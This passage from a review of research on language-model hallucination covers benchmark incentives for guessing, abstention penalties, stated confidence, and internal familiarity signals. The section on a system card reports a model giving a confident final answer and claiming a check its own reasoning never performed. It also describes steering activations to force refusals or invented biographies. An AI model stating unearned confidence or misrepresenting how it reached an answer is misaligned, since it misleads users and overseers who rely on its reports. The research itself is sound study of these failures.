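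A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and declined everything else. Both would predict text very badly, so δ would be large and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Chatbots also go through further training that can disturb calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises answers and receives scores for them. The theorem therefore explains where invented facts come from, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the chatbots people use.

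### Extending and testing the theory

A badly calibrated model can escape the bound, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their framework, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and nothing in the training text helps to tell them apart, so a new statement is probably false. A model can avoid hallucination by never innovating, but then it only repeats its training data.

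Some of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds became weaker as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend instead on the innovation rate, which is how often the model produces statements that aren't in its training text. In their framework, more text helps only if it lowers that rate.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The framework treats anything absent from the source as false, so a model that learned from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something Wikipedia doesn't contain. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this would make discovery impossible. They trained models on materials science and gene regulation,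 using datasets with different shares of facts that appear once. With a larger share, the models produced more new results that were correct, such as chemical formulas with the required properties. Patterns in the data had made some unseen answers more likely than others. Patterns also make some answers more likely in certain everyday questions about obscure subjects, as when a village's name indicates its country, so the theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't apply to those questions.

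Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of monofacts (facts that appear once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%, half the increase that the monofact rate alone would suggest. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the monofact rate.

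Miao and Kearns then trained four transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, on made-up biographies. The models were tiny by current standards. They again made fewer false statements when the training data contained fewer monofacts. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% in a model called T5-Small. The same treatment increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8–10%.

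The 40% reduction would probably do little for someone who asks about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote without being asked a question. Repetition made the model favour facts it knew well, so it less often stated ones it barely knew. When they asked T5-Small for a particular person's details, its error rate fell slightly and then returned to about its earlier level.

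### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train a model further to give answers that people find useful. This post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions. It could also teach the model to reply "I don't know" when someone asks for a private person's birthday, but it doesn't do so reliably, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score.

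Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with some invented details.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

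Test makers sometimes have a good reason to discourage abstention. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI changed how it runs a revised version of this test on 27 August 2026. It began adding an instruction not to abstain to every question, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. Models had differed widely in how often they declined to answer, which makes it hard to compare what they know. The change allows a fairer comparison, but it also means a developer gains nothing on this test by teaching a model to admit doubt.

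Post-training, like test scoring, may encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who compare answers during post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A reward model learns to imitate their judgements and passes this preference on to the model being trained.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose grading tests by the rule applied earlier to the ten river answers, under which a wrong answer loses L points and answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). A test maker who wants models to answer only above some threshold t can set that expression equal to t and solve for the penalty:

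L = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. The result is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint lists 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at the 50% threshold and to lose 0.6 at the 75% threshold.

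With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. This reverses their ranking without the penalty, although both would have scored higher by declining every question. Neither model was told of any penalty during the test.

Some school exams have long subtracted marks for wrong answers, and researchers had already used such penalties in specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, such as those for programming, because a few extra tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. A single model can then do best under every penalty by adjusting to each, whereas if the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would win under some penalties and a bold one under others. Ideally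 the penalty would match the harm an error would do, but they consider that impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the user and the application. Their thresholds are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and the developer of a medical system would still have to choose one that suits its stakes.

### Would models respond?

The remedy assumes that a model can detect, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) denies this, arguing that a language model tracks which words go together and can't detect when they have no basis in fact. On this view, a model that learns to abstain has only learned another pattern of words, and it can't determine when that pattern is appropriate.

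Training a model to abstain can raise its accuracy on the questions it still answers, which suggests that it has some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong. If it declined questions more or less at random, its accuracy on the rest would stay the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports such a rise for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training, "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. A model could earn full marks under this rule by never answering, but the training also penalised it for drifting far from its original behaviour. On PopQA, a Wikidata-based test that includes many obscure subjects, the model went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

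The model still gave wrong answers to most of the PopQA questions it attempted, so its ability to detect gaps in its knowledge was useful but weak. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also links abstention to a model's confidence, even after controlling for question difficulty.

A more modest objection is that Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the problem comes from incentives. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, but don't separate them by experiment. Either could lead a model to invent a reference to an obscure paper. If missing knowledge is the main cause and the model can't detect it, new scoring rules will help less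 than the argument implies.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether current models adjust when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer. The models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores on hard questions fell well below zero. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering the option to abstain. It tested 12 versions of four small open models with a scoring rule equivalent to the penalty. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned t, the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

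Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. But with the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. One version declined about 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. A developer who looked only at the 91% figure might conclude that the models had understood the rule.

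The models also did badly when Moon told them the chance that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, where they had to judge their own chances, the same rise in the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

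The most capable models appear to respond more. As Moon recounts, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models, and all four abstained more often at higher thresholds. But they didn't abstain enough, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored better by declining every question.

None of these models had been trained under the proposed rule, so the tests don't show what would happen if developers competed on benchmarks that used it. Moon partly addressed this by training OLMo 3, one of the small models, on questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which wasn't in the training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added the line "Keep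 your reply to a few words", the model lost this caution and answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

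## Do models sound as sure about obscure facts as about famous ones?

If a model answers when it should abstain, an unsure tone could still alert the reader. Testing whether models sound less sure about obscure subjects requires asking them about both well-known and little-known items and recording their stated confidence each time. Few studies make this comparison. In the most direct one, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to make shopping recommendations and state their confidence in them.

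Ravikumar tested Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a user's 30 most recent items and recommended ten more, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The models worked from memory, without access to the catalogue the items came from. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in that catalogue. Ravikumar used three catalogues, with about 300 users for each: 62,423 films from MovieLens, 150,346 businesses from Yelp, and 890,874 toys and games from Amazon.

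Ravikumar then divided the users by the popularity of one further item that each had chosen and the models hadn't seen. These are the Amazon results for two of the models:

| Model | Popularity of the user's unseen item | Average stated confidence | Recommendations in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Higher | about 86% | 52.1% |
| Mistral Large | Lower | about 87% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher | about 74% | 50.0% |
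| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower | about 75% | 40.0% |

(The confidence figures are the last column plus the reported calibration error. This works because both models were overconfident at every level of confidence on Amazon.)

Mistral's accuracy fell by almost half and Claude's by a fifth, while their confidence hardly changed. The gap between confidence and accuracy also widened for the other two models, by about 15 points for GPT-OSS and 17 for Llama.

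The lower-popularity group is small, however. Judging from the overall rates, it supplied only about 6% of the recommendations, or roughly 180 per model from 18 users. Claude's 10-point fall therefore has a margin of error of at least 7 points either way, though Mistral's 24-point fall is hard to explain by chance. The grouping is also indirect, because it uses the popularity of an item the user chose, not of the items the model recommended. Some substitute is needed, since an invented toy has no popularity. On Yelp, the calibration error rose by 4 points at most, and for Llama it fell slightly. MovieLens had too few users in the lower group for a comparison.

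People write far more about films than about individual toys, so comparing whole catalogues also shows whether models are less confident about obscure items. Claude's average confidence was 78% on films, and 98.8% of the films it recommended were in the catalogue. The corresponding figures were 67% and 85.6% for local businesses, and 74% and 49.4% for toys. Claude was therefore more confident about toys than about businesses, although it was wrong about toys far more often. Across all four models and three catalogues, average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% while accuracy ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Every model was underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

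### Would dropping the least confident answers help?

A shop could tolerate overconfidence if wrong recommendations had lower confidence scores than right ones, because it could discard everything below a cut-off. Ravikumar tested this with cut-offs designed to keep 80% to 95% of the recommendations that were in the catalogue. If every hallucinated recommendation had scored lower than every real one, any of these cut-offs would have removed all the hallucinations.

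In practice the filters barely lowered the hallucination rate. Over 48 combinations of model, catalogue and cut-off, the largest fall was 1.65 percentage points and the median was 0.02. In 18 combinations the rate went up. For Claude on Amazon it was 50.6% both with no filter and with the strictest one. Recalibration wouldn't help, because lowering every score for toys by the same amount would leave the recommendations in the same order.

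Ravikumar suspects that the models' confidence scores may have reflected how well a recommendation suited the user, not whether the catalogue contained it. For example, a real toy might suit a child but be missing from Amazon's list because only another shop sells it. To test this, Ravikumar tied the Yelp prompt explicitly to the catalogue. Llama's average confidence rose from 75.4% to 85.6% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 98.5%. Claude's accuracy also rose, from 85.6% to 91.1%, but its confidence fell from 67.2% to 53.0%. The wording matters, but a more precise question doesn't reliably bring confidence closer to accuracy.

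Deciding whether an item is in a catalogue is hard because models shorten titles or use alternative ones. On a hand-checked sample of Amazon items, a common text-matching rule counted 93.8% as present, while a person counted 48.9%. Ravikumar used a language model as the judge. The judge was wrong on 21.8% of the Amazon sample, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the average rates are more trustworthy than the individual verdicts. Wrong verdicts make a good confidence score look worse than it is, but they probably don't explain the filter's failure. The filter did about as badly on Yelp, where the judge was wrong on only 7.5% of the sample.

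### Stated confidence on other questions

Other recent studies of stated confidence don't separate obscure subjects from famous ones, but they show how models score their confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested open-weight models from five developers on science and mathematics questions. The models used a small set of scores, most of them high. Among models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, these scores were unrelated to accuracy. A model that gives nearly every answer one of a few high scores can do little to show that it is less sure about an obscure subject.

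Reasoning models did slightly better. OpenAI's gpt-oss family improved most, and its confidence tracked accuracy more closely on the difficult questions of GPQA and SciBench, two tests of advanced science. Müller and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, since developers don't disclose enough about how they train these models. But GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family, had the highest hallucination rate of the four models on Amazon toys and was overconfident by 43 points there. Better calibration on reasoning problems evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on factual recall.

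More capable models have the same tendency. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six frontier models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The models received either only the documents they needed or a larger collection that they had to search. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right.

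Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. In the same condition, 95% of its answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right, compared with 65% of those between 80% and 89%. But its confidence also fell too little when the task became harder. In the larger collection, its accuracy on answers with a stated confidence fell by about 9 points, while its average confidence fell by less than 4.

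Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the larger collection had a stated confidence of 80% or more. However, the grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and a provisional regrading lowers the share to about 50%. The models were also reading documents, so their errors don't show how they behave when a fact is rare in their training text.

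Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and measured how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC, for which 1 is a perfect score, was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

The studies probably disagree partly because their questions differ. Many of Müller and colleagues' questions require long chains of reasoning, in which a model can be sure of every step and still go wrong, while a trivia question mostly tests recall of one fact. But the two models in the trivia study got more than 90% of the questions right, leaving only nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Claude. That is too few to tell whether confidence predicts correctness as well on obscure facts as on famous ones.

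The confidence scores also depended on how Meyer and colleagues asked for them. When they kept the answers fixed and reworded the request without changing its meaning, the scores for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed 80%. A system that sends every answer scored below 80% to a human checker would therefore send a somewhat different set of answers after a similar rewording of its prompt.

### Answering when told to abstain

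A model also shows confidence by choosing to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this choice with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model can't search and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

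The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. Out of 100 questions, it gets 68 right. On 70% of the other 32, or about 22, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. So about 22% of all its replies are wrong, not 70%.

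The rate can mislead when readers compare models with different amounts of knowledge. A model with 30% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate gives 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, almost as many as the model in the example, although its rate is less than half as high. Headline figures can also be misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model on the original version of the test, which means that it gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

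The worked example is close to a real case. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22% of its replies are wrong and its hallucination rate is roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

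Fable 5.1 therefore gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon per 100 questions, and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is more useful depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns one point, the two score the same when a wrong answer loses about half a point, and Carbon scores higher when the penalty is larger. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, though a model could reach zero by declining every question.

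Models have improved considerably on this test. In 2025 GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of its replies were wrong. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the raw figures probably understate the progress since then.

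In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 declined far more questions about obscure entities than about famous ones, which is evidence that a model can become more cautious as subjects become less familiar. AA-Omniscience can't show whether models are equally confident about famous and obscure subjects, because it doesn't sort questions by popularity. Jackson and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, and a hard question may concern an exact figure for something well known. They also removed easy questions, which leaves little to compare the hard ones with.

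### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The model's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher.

Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without search, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An organisation that switches to a newer model because it answers more questions correctly may therefore also receive more false statements, particularly if the new model answers difficult questions that the old one declined.

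The Opus 5 card also describes cases in which the model sounded sure despite doubts in its own reasoning. Anthropic used automated tools to review summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the model's private reasoning didn't support. In one example, the model had to choose the correct drawing of an unfolded cube. In its reasoning, it did little more than recall that the usual answer to such puzzles is B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked.

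In a case like this, the model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a reviewer who can read the reasoning might catch the problem, but a user who sees only the answer has no warning. Anthropic calls the number of such cases surprising but doesn't give a rate. Most of the cases involved mathematics, and all came from training, where guessing may be rewarded. They don't show how often the same thing happens when a user asks about a little-known drug or court case.

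Anthropic's staff and outside testers who tried the model before its release complained that it made overconfident claims and often then retracted them, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to training. Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card with internal records. Mythos 5 judged that the draft understated measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later withdrawing them. Anthropic revised the card in response and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

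Opus 5 did much better in a test where it could look things up. A simulated colleague gave it a faulty command for a software tool that it hadn't seen in training and asked it to do something similar. A guessed command could have changed the system, so the right response was to read the tool's documentation first. Opus 5 did this almost every time and scored higher than any earlier Claude model. It can evidently be careful with something unfamiliar when it has a source to check. On a factual question without search, it can only rely on memory or express doubt.

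### One account out of two

An answer can also sound too sure without being false, as when sources disagree about a little-documented fact and the model gives only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions for which reputable sources support different answers. The researchers found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from a training set, then checked that independent sources supported each answer.

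One question asks for Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Models answer from memory. A reply fails if it contains a wrong answer or no documented one. Otherwise, it is complete if it gives every documented answer and partial if it leaves any out.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
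| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.9% | 42.5% | 51.7% |

Kimi K3 had the highest share of complete replies among the 32 models, and it would have scored almost 98% on a test that accepted either answer. Small models such as Gemma 4 12B often fail outright. The strongest models hardly ever do, but they leave out a documented answer nearly half the time.

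Models were more likely to recall a fact at all when more web pages supported the more common answer, and more likely to give both answers when more pages supported the less common one. How rare an answer is therefore affects which version of a fact a reader receives, even when the subject is as famous as Mother Teresa.

Leaving out the second answer isn't always a serious fault. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, so that date may be an old confusion rather than a real dispute. ElephantBench also doesn't collect confidence ratings from models, and it has no matching set of well-known facts for comparison. Partial answers are still a problem for oversight, because a checker who looks one up may find a reputable source that supports it and approve it without learning that another source contradicts it.

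## Can a model tell internally that a case is obscure?

A model's internal activity changes between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, even though the confidence it states may hardly change. A model splits text into small pieces called tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The Polish model Bielik-11B, for example, has 50 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A familiarity signal is a pattern in the activations that indicates how well the model knows the person or thing in a question. Researchers can read this signal before the model starts its answer.

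To do so, they record the activations at the end of many questions, some about names the model should know and others about invented names. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(real) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts only w and b, and the model itself stays the same. A probe this simple can't look up a name or reason about it. If it can sort names that weren't in its training set, the information must already be present in the activations in an easily readable form. (A cruder sign of obscurity is the probability a model gives to the name itself, which Draetta and colleagues found to be generally lower for long-tail entities.)

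### How recognising a name prevents a refusal

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do use it, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

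They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are each active on a narrow range of text. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, regardless of the type of entity. One of the "unknown" features was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

Artificially strengthening this feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening a "known" feature made the model invent details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

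The features seem to work partly by controlling how the model retrieves facts. Certain components, called attention heads, normally carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins, and the "unknown" feature makes them draw less on the name. But the model's answers about its own knowledge reflect little of this information about whether a name is known. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

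Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline questions by default. Any question activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model respond. Haiku therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Strengthening the "known answer" features makes Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

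This is only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and interesting effects usually required activating features much more strongly than normal.

### Twelve models and 1,440 Polish names

These experiments treat familiarity as all or nothing, but oversight also requires knowing how obscure a real entity is. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the signal comes in degrees. The test set has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten equal bands by their Polish Wikipedia page views over a year. It also has 240 invented names that follow the rules of Polish word formation and are about as long as the real ones.

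Brzezinka asked twelve models who or what each name was and recorded the activations at the end of the question. Brzezinka then trained a probe to distinguish names in the three highest popularity bands from invented names, and compared the probe's scores for the real entities with their page views. The last column gives the rank correlation, averaged over the four kinds of entity.

| Family | Training | Models | Correlation with page views |
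|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Mainly for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | General models trained further on Polish | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Probes could separate real from invented names in every model family, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 for the largest model in each. Part of this may come from the spelling of the names, since a classifier given only their letters reached 0.79. Only the Polish-adapted models also tracked degrees of popularity.

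Further training on Polish text probably explains the difference, since it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1. A model trained on little text about Poland may have almost as little information on a famous Polish writer as on a minor one. Asking the questions in English didn't strengthen Gemma-4's signal, so its difficulty seems to be with the names rather than the Polish language. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3's correlation hardly changed between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

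The four families are a small sample, and page views are a poor measure of how often an obscure entity appears in a model's training data, so the correlations may understate how well the signal tracks exposure. Even so, an organisation working in a region with little coverage in the training data can't assume that the signal will rank real cases by obscurity just because it detects invented ones.

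In Bielik-11B, accuracy followed the same gradient, rising from 6% in the least-viewed band to 68% in the most-viewed. The signal still helped to predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type, which suggests that it contains information beyond popularity.

### Knowing and deciding to abstain

Brzezinka also changed the signal to see whether refusals would follow. This part used Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four largest models that ever declined, and an older set of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Subtracting the average activations for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones gives a direction in the activations, from unfamiliar to familiar. During each answer, Brzezinka pushed the activations along this direction at a single layer:

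new h = h + α × rms(h) × d

Here, d is the direction, rms(h) is the typical size of an activation, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α makes the athlete seem more familiar to the model, and a negative α makes the athlete seem less familiar. The table gives the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Athletes | No push | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
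|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

Pushes of the same strength in random directions never caused a refusal and, at the highest strengths, reduced every answer to nonsense.

Steering doesn't change the facts a model has stored. The model that declined every question about famous athletes still had its information about them, and the one that answered every question about invented athletes made up fluent biographies. The familiarity signal can therefore determine whether a model answers, regardless of whether it has the relevant knowledge.

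The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without a single refusal, although a probe could read an internal signal of obscurity in all of them. Gemma-4-12B declined between 52% and 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time on cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies. Developers who want a model to abstain on obscure cases may therefore find that it already has the internal signal but lacks a rule for acting on it.

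The steering result comes from one model and one kind of entity, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it. The steering also acted throughout the answer, whereas the probe reads the signal at the end of the question. The experiment shows that changing the familiarity signal can control refusals, but not that the model's refusals normally depend on it.

### Familiarity is not truth

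The main objection to using the signal as a warning is that a model can be familiar with a subject and still be wrong about it. A model might claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he built his political career, because it has often read the two names together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that such an error looks like correct recall inside the model, because both draw on what the model has learned about the subject.

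One study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on the name. Otherwise they called it unassociated, because the model would have produced much the same guess for almost anyone.

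The balance between these errors depends heavily on popularity. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Subject's Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

About 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects were associated, compared with 29% on the most popular. Probes detected only unassociated errors well. The best probe separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. After Llama was trained to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

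A perfect familiarity filter, one that blocked every unassociated error and nothing else, would let through 66% of the answers about the most popular subjects, and 21% of those (14 of every 66) would be wrong. For the least popular subjects it would let through only 6%, and about one in six of those would be wrong, though that figure is imprecise because the percentages are so small. The objection therefore matters most for well-known subjects. For very obscure ones, the filter would block nearly all the errors but leave few answers to use.

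The result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they defined associated errors as those that depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But other measurements support it. Activations for the name were about as strong in associated errors as in correct answers, and weaker in unassociated errors.

Larger models also make errors about familiar people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because it strongly associates him with the theory. Error rates for GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models ranged from 2.5%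 to 37%, and models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues didn't examine activations, but a measure of familiarity could hardly catch these errors, because both scientists are familiar.

Activations may still contain some information about whether recall has succeeded. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 for the same facts in several wordings and studied those it got right in some wordings and wrong in others. It completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise with "mathematics", but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this wasn't clear from the biographical information.

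Jiang and colleagues then tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer from layer to layer. It usually rose steeply in the middle to later layers for correct answers, but often rose only near the end for wrong ones. A classifier based on these curves detected failures with 88% success. However, in a sample the researchers sorted by hand, only about half of the failures named a wrong entity. The others were vague or irrelevant, and may be easier to detect than a confident false answer.

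### Questions that invite an answer

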